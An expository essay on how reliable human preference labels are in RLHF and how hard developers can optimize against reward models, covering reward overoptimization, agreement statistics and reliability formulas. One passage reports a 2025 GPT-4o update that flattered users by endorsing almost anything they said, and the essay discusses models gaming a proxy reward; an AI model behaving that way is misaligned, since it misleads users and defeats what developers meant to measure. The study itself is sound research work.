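# How reliable must a preference signal be before optimizing harder against it helps?

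## What is being optimized, and why would its reliability matter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a family of methods for adjusting an AI system toward outputs that people like. Chatbot developers use it for qualities that no program can check. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on the subject, gives some examples, such as which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, and which tone is kinder. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation, but most people can pick the clearer of two. Developers therefore collect many such choices, fit a model that predicts them, and train the chatbot to produce outputs that the model scores highly. People sometimes choose by mistake or on a whim, and the model adds errors of its own. How hard it is worth optimizing for the model's scores depends on how large these errors are and what kind they are.

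### From two answers to a score

In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert compares two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B attributes the color to light, the atmosphere "and stuff". Suppose five people read both answers, and four choose A and one chooses B.

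Each of the five choices is a preference label, a recorded judgment of which of two responses is better. The judge can also be an AI model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody outside the companies knows how this work is divided between people and AI models for the latest chatbots. Labels record less than the judgments behind them. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had early raters place each pair on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but kept only the direction for training, so the labels didn't show how strong each preference was. A label is also only relative, so if both answers about the sky were wrong, the less wrong one would still win.

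The next step turns labels into numbers. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives any response a single score, and developers train it until its scores predict the labels. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, since only differences count. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to train simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short video clips. They likened the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points gives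 the chance that one player beats the other.

Training raises the probability P that the reward model assigns to the choices people made, by minimizing the average of −log P over the labels. For the vote on the sky, the best fit is a predicted probability of 80%, which means a lead for A of log 4, or 1.39. The dissenting vote shrinks A's lead rather than counting as a mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed separately for carelessness by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time, however lopsided the comparison. The same four-to-one vote then implies a lead of about 1.61. They assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, so even this simple score depends partly on a guess about the noise.

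A reward model must also score responses that no one has judged. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on up to 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to score new summaries that their system wrote.

### What it means to optimize harder

With a reward model in hand, a developer can improve the answers in two main ways. Best-of-N sampling leaves the chatbot as it is: draw N answers to the same question, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, by generating answers over and over and making the high-scoring ones more probable. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

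reward = score − β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The average of that logarithm over the new model's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the outputs have moved from the starting model's, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A smaller β allows a larger divergence.

For best-of-N a formula replaces the measurement. Line up all possible answers by score and give each a rank u between 0 and 1. The starting model draws ranks evenly, while the highest of N draws has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence of that density from the flat one is

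KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Stiennon and colleagues gave this result in a footnote, and later studies treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is close when the N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, as is probably usual for answers of more than a few words. It is loose for a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats however large N becomes. They also showed that best-of-N can beat a single draw from the starting model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, because each of N + 1 independent draws has the same chance of having the top score.

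| N | KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate over one draw, by score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |

Optimizing harder means raising N or allowing a larger KL divergence. The number of draws needed climbs steeply with KL divergence, since each quadrupling of N adds less than 1.4 nats. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) went as far as N = 60,000 and reached only about 10 nats. They also found that reinforcement learning takes far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve answers and to make them worse, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. It does work well for adjusting how hard a single method optimizes.

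When the developer optimizes harder, the proxy score rises. This score stands in for true quality, which is whatever the developer wanted to measure. For the question about the sky, true quality might be whether a reader comes away with a correct explanation in one sentence. Because true quality is hard to measure, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in its place. The gold model labeled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real labels can also differ from what people intend, and that their setup does not include this difference.

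In several experiments, true quality first rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The falling stage is overoptimization. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does worse on fresh examples of the same test. An overoptimized model does better even on fresh examples, but worse at what the test was meant to measure.

Reliability matters because picking the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores err upward. If 16 answers to a question are equally good and their scores differ only through normally distributed error, the top score will typically be about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, even though that answer is no better than the others. If the scores had no error, a lead of that size would entirely reflect better quality. Actual signals fall between these extremes.

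### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Random error varies independently from one judgment to the next. For example, one of the five judges might misread answer A or click the wrong button, but on another day the mistake might affect a different judgment or not happen at all. Averaging over more judges reduces this error.

A systematic error is one that many judgments share. Suppose the chatbot also offers an answer C that is three paragraphs long, though the user asked for one sentence, and most people pick it because it looks thorough. A panel of a hundred will choose C more confidently than a panel of five, and will be just as wrong. The reward model can add to such a bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the edits shortened a summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models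 scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model and withdrew it three days later because the model had begun to endorse almost anything users told it. According to Lambert's summary of OpenAI's account, part of the reward came from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that part overpowered the rest during reinforcement learning. If users tend to reward agreement, ten times as many clicks would only have measured that tendency more precisely, not corrected it.

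Random and systematic error can be hard to tell apart in real data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that disagreement is mostly random error when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality meet these conditions, and that questions of value often do not. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some of those reversals could be due to chance, since removing any raters can change a majority, so the lean is better evidence of systematic error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that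 working conditions change how a person labels during a session. One rater's tiredness looks like random error, but if the same long shift tires every rater, and tired raters favor the same sort of answer, the error no longer averages out.

Psychologists who design tests make a parallel distinction between reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that comes from real differences rather than random error, on a scale from 0 to 1. Validity is how well the measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". The rater may give the same verdicts month after month, which makes the labels reliable, but they are not valid if the developer had emotional support in mind. Repeating the questions will never reveal the problem, and comparing raters with one another may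 not either, because a taste they all share raises their agreement and is counted as signal.

### What "not reliable enough" could mean

Write Q(N) for the average true quality of the answer that best-of-N returns, so that Q(1) is the quality of the starting model. Someone who calls a signal too unreliable to optimize against could have any of three things in mind:

- Optimization gains little. Q(N) keeps rising, but so slowly that the improvement hardly repays the cost of drawing 64 answers.
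- Optimization stops gaining. Q(N) levels off, and further draws buy nothing.
- Optimization does harm. Q(N) falls as N grows.

The harm from optimizing too hard varies in degree. Q(64) may be lower than Q(16) but still well above Q(1), in which case the developer optimized too much but was right to do some optimization.

Mathematicians have made similar distinctions about Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which optimization remains useful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend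 the analysis to errors that depend on the goal itself. These categories describe the limit of ever stricter selection, and a developer who stops at N = 64 may be far from that limit. Optimizing against a signal that is benign in this sense can still improve the true goal too little to justify the effort.

The question is whether there is a level of reliability below which raising N, say from 16 to 64, no longer raises Q(N), and whether that level is the same for every kind of error. The same question applies to reinforcement learning, with the permitted KL divergence in place of N.

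The reliability required depends on whether the preference signal is a single label, an average of several labels, or the reward model's scores. Stiennon and colleagues measured something close to all three on a summarization task. When comparing pairs of summaries, their researchers agreed with a single hired labeler 77.7% of the time and with the pooled verdict of at least three labelers 84.4% of the time. They agreed with the reward model 78.0% of the time, about as often as with a single labeler. The standard errors run from two to four percentage points, so the lead of the pooled labels over the reward model could be due to chance. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning act only on the reward model's scores, so better labels help only to the extent that they improve those scores. The agreement percentages also don't translate directly into reliabilities, because two people flipping coins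 would agree half the time with a reliability of zero.

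## How is an agreement rate turned into a reliability?

An agreement rate measures how often two fallible judgments match, but a developer wants to know how close either one is to the truth. Psychologists had the same problem with mental tests, because nobody can measure a person's real ability directly, and they had worked out most of the algebra by the 1920s.

### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats every measurement as a sum:

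observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average that endless independent repetitions would give. Errors therefore average zero and do not correlate with true scores, so the variances add up:

reliability = Var(true) / Var(observed) = Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Nobody can observe the true scores, but a second measurement makes it possible to estimate reliability. If two raters score the same answers with independent and equally large errors, their scores share only the true score, so the correlation between the raters equals the reliability. Each rater's correlation with the true score is higher, at √reliability, because the true score contains no error. If the raters correlate at 0.60 with each other, each correlates at about 0.77 with the true score. The true score includes any bias that would recur every time the measurement was repeated.

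Random error also weakens the correlation with anything else one might measure, an effect called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* explains why independent errors in x and y weaken their correlation. The errors don't change the covariance, but they increase both standard deviations. Since the correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, it moves closer to zero.

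In *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, Traub dates the theory to 1904, when Charles Spearman published the correction for attenuation. (The square-root result came later, from Abelson in 1911 and Kelley in 1916.) Spearman applied the correction to Karl Pearson's finding that brothers correlate at about 0.5 in both mental and physical traits. His corrected figure for mental ability was 0.8, which amounts to assuming a reliability of about 0.62. Pearson was furious and objected that the formula could produce correlations above 1, and that if two of Spearman's observers correlated at only 0.22, they must have been "the most incompetent observers". Spearman attributed the correlations above 1 to sampling error.

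Attenuation still makes results hard to interpret. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges' scores with ratings from workers, who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. After calibration, the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. That is low, but if the ratings had a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect judge could explain only 40%. Each response was rated by only one worker, so it is impossible to tell from these data how much of the unexplained variance is noise in the workers' ratings.

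### Taking chance out of agreement

Preference labels record a choice rather than a score, and two raters will sometimes make the same choice by luck. Cohen's kappa is the best-known correction:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the agreement rate, and C is the agreement rate expected if the raters chose independently while keeping their usual share of each category. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* gives an example in which two people sort 100 remarks into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. One labels 30 of the remarks as statements and the other labels 40, so C is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.35.

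If a developer shuffles which response comes first, raters should choose "first" about half the time. Then C, the agreement expected by chance, is 1/2, and kappa is 2A − 1, where A is the observed agreement rate. An agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46.

The correction for chance agreement depends on how the choices are recorded. If two raters compare a new chatbot with an old one, and each picks the new one at random 95% of the time without reading anything, they agree on 90.5% of comparisons. Kappa is zero if their choices are recorded as "new" or "old", but 0.81 if the same choices are recorded as "first" or "second" in shuffled order. Zero is the right value for judging whether the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and 0.81 is right for judging whether they agree about which chatbot is better.

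Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen sort ten items into two categories and disagree on four. Together they use one category 14 times and the other 6 times. Two values drawn at random from those 20 would differ 44% of the time, so their 60% agreement is barely better than chance, and alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.44, or about 0.10.

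Alpha can handle any number of raters, missing data, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. For numerical ratings, it also connects to classical test theory. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha is then 1 minus the ratio of within-item variance to total variance, or 1 minus the share of variance that is error. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package of that name, links this version to a standard analysis-of-variance model. With balanced two-way choices and many comparisons, alpha also comes to 2A − 1.

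If two raters agree at rate A, the reliability of a single label is 2A − 1. A label scores +1 if the rater picks the first response and −1 otherwise. If a share q of all raters would pick the first response, the label's true score is 2q − 1, and two raters drawn at random agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals ½ + ½(2q − 1)². Over many comparisons with the response order shuffled, the true scores have variance 2A − 1 and the labels have variance 1. Reliability is the ratio of the two, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a single recorded label a reliability of 0.46. Estimating how often the label is right, or how clearly the rater perceived the difference in quality before reducing it to one choice, requires an assumption about where the errors fall.

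### Two conversions

The simplest assumption is that every comparison is equally hard, so that every rater is right with the same probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A more realistic model lets the difficulty vary. Suppose the difference in quality between the two responses follows a normal distribution centered on zero. Each rater perceives that difference plus a normal error of their own, and picks whichever response seems better. The perceived differences have a reliability r, which is the correlation between the differences two raters perceive. The raters agree whenever those differences have the same sign.

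The probability of that comes from geometry. Two normal variables with correlation r behave like the shadows of one random point on two lines that cross at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction, and its two shadows have opposite signs for a share θ/π of directions. So A = 1 − θ/π, or

A = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which gives r = sin(π × (A − 1/2))

The perceived difference in quality has a correlation of √r with the real difference, so by the same formula, the chance that a single label is right is 1/2 + arcsin(√r)/π. The chance of a correct choice rises with the quality gap along an S-shaped curve, much like the Bradley-Terry curve used to train reward models.

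Here are both conversions for three agreement rates that span much of the published range, whose sources the next section covers.

| Agreement rate | Reliability of the label (2A − 1) | Label is right, equal difficulty | Reliability of the perceived difference, normal model | Label is right, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 75.5% | 0.40 | 71.7% |
| 73% | 0.46 | 83.9% | 0.66 | 80.2% |
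| 81% | 0.62 | 89.4% | 0.83 | 86.3% |

The normal model gives a higher reliability but a lower accuracy. Its reliability is higher because it describes the perception behind the label, while the other reliability describes the label itself, which is a coarser measurement because it leaves out the strength of the preference.

The accuracies differ because the models treat close calls differently. At 63% agreement, the equal-difficulty model has both raters right on 57% of comparisons and both wrong on 6%. In the normal model, errors are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality, where each rater is close to guessing and two raters often choose the same wrong answer. Both are right on 53% of comparisons and both wrong on 10%, so the same agreement rate comes with more errors.

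If raters err independently and no pair fools most of them, the equal-difficulty model's p is the highest average accuracy consistent with an agreement rate of A. The lowest is A itself, which occurs when every pair is either obvious or a coin flip. So 63% agreement is compatible with labels that are right anywhere from 63% to 75.5% of the time. The normal model falls inside that range at all three agreement rates, and its assumption of many middling pairs with some easy and some hopeless ones is more believable than either extreme. If the two responses are independent draws and the rater's errors on them are independent too, the model's reliability figure for the difference between them also equals the reliability of the rater's impression of a single response. This is useful because best-of-N selects on scores for single responses.

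### Adding raters

In 1910 Spearman and William Brown published, in adjacent articles, a formula for what happens when one averages k measurements that each have reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging k judgments divides the error variance by k and does not change the true variance. For preference labels, one can average either ratings, if raters give them, or votes.

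| Agreement rate | Impressions: 1, 3 and 5 raters | Votes: 1, 3 and 5 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.40, 0.66, 0.77 | 0.26, 0.51, 0.64 |
| 73% | 0.66, 0.85, 0.91 | 0.46, 0.72, 0.81 |
| 81% | 0.83, 0.93, 0.96 | 0.62, 0.83, 0.89 |

Averaging the impressions of three raters at 63% agreement is about as good as using one rater at 73% agreement. The gain in accuracy again depends on the close calls. If all pairs are equally difficult, a majority vote at 63% agreement raises accuracy from 75.5% to 85% with three raters and 90% with five. Under the normal model, even averaging the full impressions gives only 80% with three raters and 84% with five, because more opinions help least on nearly tied pairs.

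The formula can also be solved for the number of ratings needed to reach a given reliability. Lyu and Thompson used it to estimate how reliably their data ranked occupations by how acceptable workers found the AI responses, and got a reliability of 0.093. Reaching 0.8 would take about 39 times as many ratings per occupation. Reliability also falls when the things being compared barely differ, so the low figure doesn't prove that the workers rated carelessly.

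The formula is exact for a single score if its assumptions hold. Kutlu (2026) proved in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* that the version for measurements with many dimensions, such as a language model's internal representation of a caption, underestimates the benefit of averaging unless the noise is spread across dimensions in the same proportions as the signal. On captions of video clips, however, the prediction was only about 0.01 too low.

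### More raters or more items?

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity. Real data contain error from several sources, and some of it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. Generalizability theory, introduced by Lee Cronbach and colleagues in 1963, estimates the error from each source separately.

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied it to a benchmark of their own. Eight language models each summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, 6,960 ratings in all. The reliability of the resulting ranking of models, which the theory calls a generalizability coefficient, is

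G = M / (M + MR/r + MI/i + E/(r × i))

where r is the number of raters and i the number of items (here, sentences). M is the variance between the models' true averages. MR is the variance from raters favoring different models, MI the variance from models doing better on some sentences than others, and E is what remains.

Only more raters can reduce MR/r. With three raters, G was 0.34, and no number of sentences could have raised it to 0.8, the conventional standard. With 27 raters, the same 290 sentences would have been enough. A standard statistical test had found 19 of the 28 pairwise differences between models significant, but none remained significant once Sadab and Sakhawat treated the raters as a sample from a larger population. Claude-3-Haiku ranked first or last depending on which rater they left out.

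Even 27 may be optimistic. The raters' disagreement about models was larger than the differences between the models' averages (a mean square of 20.25 against 11.85). The usual way to estimate M subtracts the raters' mean square from the models', which gives a negative number here, so the data don't establish that the models differ at all. The estimate of how much raters vary is also imprecise because it rests on three people.

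Raters who disagree only in how generous they are don't distort the ranking. The raters' average marks ranged from 2.86 to 4.35, but a generous rater raises all eight models' marks equally, so G doesn't include generosity. These differences in generosity did lower alpha to 0.014, while the correlations between raters were about 0.17. One reason to ask for comparisons rather than marks is that comparisons remove the effect of generosity.

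The raters also differed in how much they favored length. One gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, another gave less than a tenth, and the third showed no clear preference. A preference specific to one rater goes into MR, and its effect on the average shrinks as more raters are added. If all three had shared it equally, it would have gone into M and counted as quality.

### When the assumptions fail

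The assumption of independent errors has had critics from the beginning. According to Traub, Brown argued in 1910 that measurement errors are not really random, and in 1913 reported data he thought proved it. Spearman replied that the correction was meant only for accidental errors, and that if someone took two tests while ill and did badly on both, the remedy was a better experiment.

That remedy is often unavailable for preference labels, because the shared error comes from the raters themselves. Suppose raters agree on 73% of comparisons, and a quarter of the variance their perceptions share comes from a liking for long answers. The agreement rate and the reliability of 0.66 are the same as they would be without that bias, but a rater picks the better answer about 75% of the time instead of 80%.

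Asking one person the same question twice also produces dependent answers. Kelley objected to estimating reliability by repeating a test because people remember their first answers, and Kuder and Richardson later raised the same objection. A rater's consistency over time is worth knowing, but it reflects personal quirks as well as memory, so it usually overstates how well a second rater would agree with the first.

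The conversions also assume that all raters are trying to perceive the same ranking. If 70% of people always prefer a brief answer to a thorough one and 30% always prefer the thorough one, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time. The equal-difficulty model converts that into raters who are right 70% of the time, which counts the minority's settled preference as error. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, cite evidence of this problem in emotional support and similar conversations, where agreement about quality stays low even with 100 ratings per item and disagreements follow raters' identity and culture. Averaging 100 ratings would still produce a very stable number, but it would describe the preferences of that particular mix of raters.

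Finally, an agreement rate depends on which responses are being compared. The raters who agree 73% of the time under the normal model have a reliability of 0.66. If the differences in quality between responses were half as large, as might happen when the responses all come from one well-trained model, the raters' reliability would drop to 0.33 and their agreement to 61%, even though their errors would be no bigger.

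## How reliable are human preference labels?

Published agreement rates between people who compare AI responses range from about 56%, barely above chance, to about 81%. These rates imply a reliability of 0.12 to 0.62 for a single label. Much of the spread probably comes from what people compare and how researchers count ties, rather than from how careful the people are.

### Agreement between people

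The early figures on agreement come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed with a hired labeler 77.7% of the time but with one another only about 73% of the time. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that the labelers behind the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so high agreement doesn't seem to depend on screening. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labeled its data.

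Two results from 2023 need more careful interpretation. *AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues, compared each rater's choice with the majority of three other raters and found 66% agreement. A majority is steadier than one person, so two individual raters would have agreed less often, about 62% of the time if all comparisons were equally hard. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, experts could declare a tie between two chatbot answers. They agreed 63% of the time if a tie counts as a third possible answer, and 81% of the time if tie votes are excluded. Both figures come from the same experts judging the same chatbot answers, but the higher one leaves out many of the closest calls.

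More recent studies extend the range downward. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) asked 288 people which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive, and any two of them agreed only 56.0% of the time. In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had three people read seven conversations between a person and a chatbot and predict which replies that person had preferred. Their predictions matched 57.6% of the time. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed some of Anthropic's 2022 comparisons to 50 new participants, who agreed with the recorded labels 56.1% of the time. At the high end, three PhD students in *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) judged 300 pairs of Chinese-language responses, with ties allowed, and their agreement was between 76.7% and 80.0%.

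| What people compared | Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Reliability of one label | Reliability of the perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Researcher and hired labeler | Two | 77.7% | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| InstructGPT answers, 2022 | Two labelers | Ranking, ties allowed | 72.6% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Researcher and crowdworker | Two | 63% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
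| AlpacaFarm, 2023 | One rater and the majority of three | Two | 66% | under 0.32 | under 0.48 |
| MT-Bench, 2023, with ties | Two experts | Three | 63% | 0.26 to 0.45 | – |
| MT-Bench, 2023, without ties | Two experts | Two | 81% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Chinese-language responses, 2025 | Two PhD students | Three | 76.7% to 80.0% | 0.53 to 0.70 | – |
| Persuasive arguments, 2026 | Two members of the public | Two | 56.0% | 0.12 | 0.19 |
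| Emotional conversations, 2026 | Two people predicting a third person's choice | Two | 57.6% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2026 | New participant and old label | Two | 56.1% | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The last two columns use the conversions from the previous section. With three options, the reliability depends on how often raters choose a tie. If they almost never do, chance agreement is one half, as with two options. If they choose all three options equally often, chance agreement is one third, so the same agreement rate implies a higher reliability. The ranges in the table cover both cases. For the persuasive arguments, Bamberger and colleagues also calculated Krippendorff's alpha directly and got 0.118, almost exactly what the conversion gives.

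### Why some figures are so much higher

One likely reason for the gap in agreement is that the responses Jin and colleagues used differed more in quality. They collected responses from 65 models, the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest, then grouped similar responses and took one from each group. Many of their pairs must have had an obvious winner. The arguments about plastics all came from one model writing on one topic. Under the normal model from the previous section, equally careful raters would agree 56% of the time instead of 78% if the differences in quality were about a quarter as large. Nobody measured those differences separately, so the low agreement on persuasion doesn't show whether the 288 raters were careless.

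A vague question also lowers agreement. The three raters in the study by Lubrano and colleagues agreed 74.6% of the time on yes-or-no questions about how the person in the conversation wanted the chatbot to behave, much more often than they agreed on overall preference. Chance explains part of the difference, because some answers were much more common than others, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was also higher, at 0.38 to 0.51 for the three pairs of raters, against −0.02 to 0.23 for overall preference. The raters could often tell what the person wanted the chatbot to do and still disagree about which reply did it best. Seven conversations are too few to estimate any of these numbers precisely.

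That task also differs from ordinary labeling because it has a right answer: what the person in the conversation actually chose. The three raters matched it 50.0%, 63.1% and 72.2% of the time. Two raters at 72% and 50% will often disagree even though one is a fairly good judge, so low average agreement can hide large differences in skill.

For general chatbot answers, agreement rates in the 60s and 70s are most common. Jin and colleagues put the usual range in earlier work at 60% to 75%, which corresponds to a label reliability of 0.2 to 0.5. At least half of the variance in a typical human preference label therefore comes from something other than raters' shared views.

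### Asking the same person twice

Two people may disagree because they want different things, or because one or both would have answered differently on another day. The only way to tell these apart is to ask the same people the same question again, and few datasets include such repeats.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. Ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

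| First answer | Same side on repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

About a third of these people's choices had changed three days later, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and were as well placed as anyone to know what they wanted. The pairs were not unusually close either, because the researchers had picked those in which the personal details changed the answer most.

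With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high seventies, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so in some of the 24 mismatches they may have switched to a tie rather than reversed their preference. If those participants had been required to pick one of the two options, about half would have matched their first answer by chance.

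Lubrano and colleagues found a smaller piece of evidence by accident. One of their three raters was the person in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this rater correctly predicted only 60% of their own earlier choices, a slightly lower share than they got right for other people.

To see what a repeat measures that a second rater does not, divide the variance in perceived quality differences into three parts. The shared part is what raters have in common, including any bias they all have. The personal part is one rater's lasting taste. The momentary part is whatever would change if the same rater answered again, such as a misreading or a passing mood. Then

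reliability between raters = shared / (shared + personal + momentary)

reliability within one rater = (shared + personal) / (shared + personal + momentary)

The personal share of the variance is the difference between raters' reliability with themselves and their reliability with each other. Suppose raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, as in Anthropic's early data, and with themselves 68% of the time. Under the normal model, those rates correspond to reliabilities of 0.40 and 0.54, so 40% of the variance would be shared, 14% personal and 46% momentary. This split is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different people doing different tasks. But if it were roughly right, most disagreement between raters would come from judgments that the same rater might well have made differently on another occasion. Raters who remembered their first answers would also be more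 likely to repeat them, which would make the momentary share look smaller than it is.

A model could predict people's choices more often than people repeat them. A repeat can fail because of an error in either of two answers, while a prediction is compared with only one answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a reward model that predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, close to the 73.9% that participants repeated. If every comparison were equally hard, a model that knew each person's lasting preference would match about 85% of their choices, so the reward model may still have had plenty of room to improve.

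### Defending a choice one did not make

Psychologists have known since 2005 that people often fail to notice when an experimenter switches something they have just chosen, an effect called choice blindness. In the original study, participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the other face. Wu adapted the experiment to preference labeling. Each of the 50 participants compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the rejected response as the participant's choice and asked why it was better.

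Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had picked an answer that explained why people associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the rival answer, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment does not show that 91% of labels are wrong, or that any particular share of them is. Participants made their choices before the swap and were not asked to choose again. The explanation page showed only one response, so anyone who wanted to object had to rely on memory. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of it. Wu replies that silence has the same effect as not noticing, because the labeling platform stores the wrong label either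 way. That is true if something has changed the label, but this doesn't usually happen in ordinary labeling.

The experiment shows that a sensible written explanation is weak evidence for the label beside it. If a rater clicks the wrong button, or a software bug reverses the labels, asking for reasons probably won't reveal the error. The result is also consistent with many of these preferences being weakly held, but repeating the comparisons would test that more directly.

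### Estimates for individual raters

Average agreement rates treat all raters as equally good. When several people label each comparison, researchers can estimate the accuracy of each one. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, did this for two public datasets with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method alternates between two steps:

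1. Estimate the true answer to each comparison (A, B or a tie) from the labels, giving more weight to raters who seem accurate.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the true answer is A, B or a tie.

A rater's score is the average of their accuracies on each of the three possible true answers. In MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons and 227 raters, the mean score was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, but they had labeled too few comparisons for their scores to be reliable. In HelpSteer2, the mean score was 0.617, and scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

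These scores are higher than the reliability of the labels. Someone who answered at random would get 0.33, so on a scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the MultiPref mean is 0.47. Agreement depends on two raters both being right, so if the three true answers are equally common and errors are spread evenly, the reliability of a single label is the square of the rescaled score, or about 0.22 for MultiPref and 0.18 for HelpSteer2. Both are near the bottom of the range for general chatbot answers, perhaps because recognizing a tie is harder than picking a winner.

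Each of the six HelpSteer2 scores describes a group of people. The dataset doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first label on a comparison as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Mixing people this way would normally make the scores more alike, so individual raters may differ more than these scores do. In both datasets, the method also takes its "true" answers from the raters themselves. If nearly all of them like long responses, the few who don't will get low scores.

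### Error, taste or no preference at all

How worrying 63% agreement is depends on why the labelers disagree. Researchers have offered three explanations, and each gives a different estimate of reliability.

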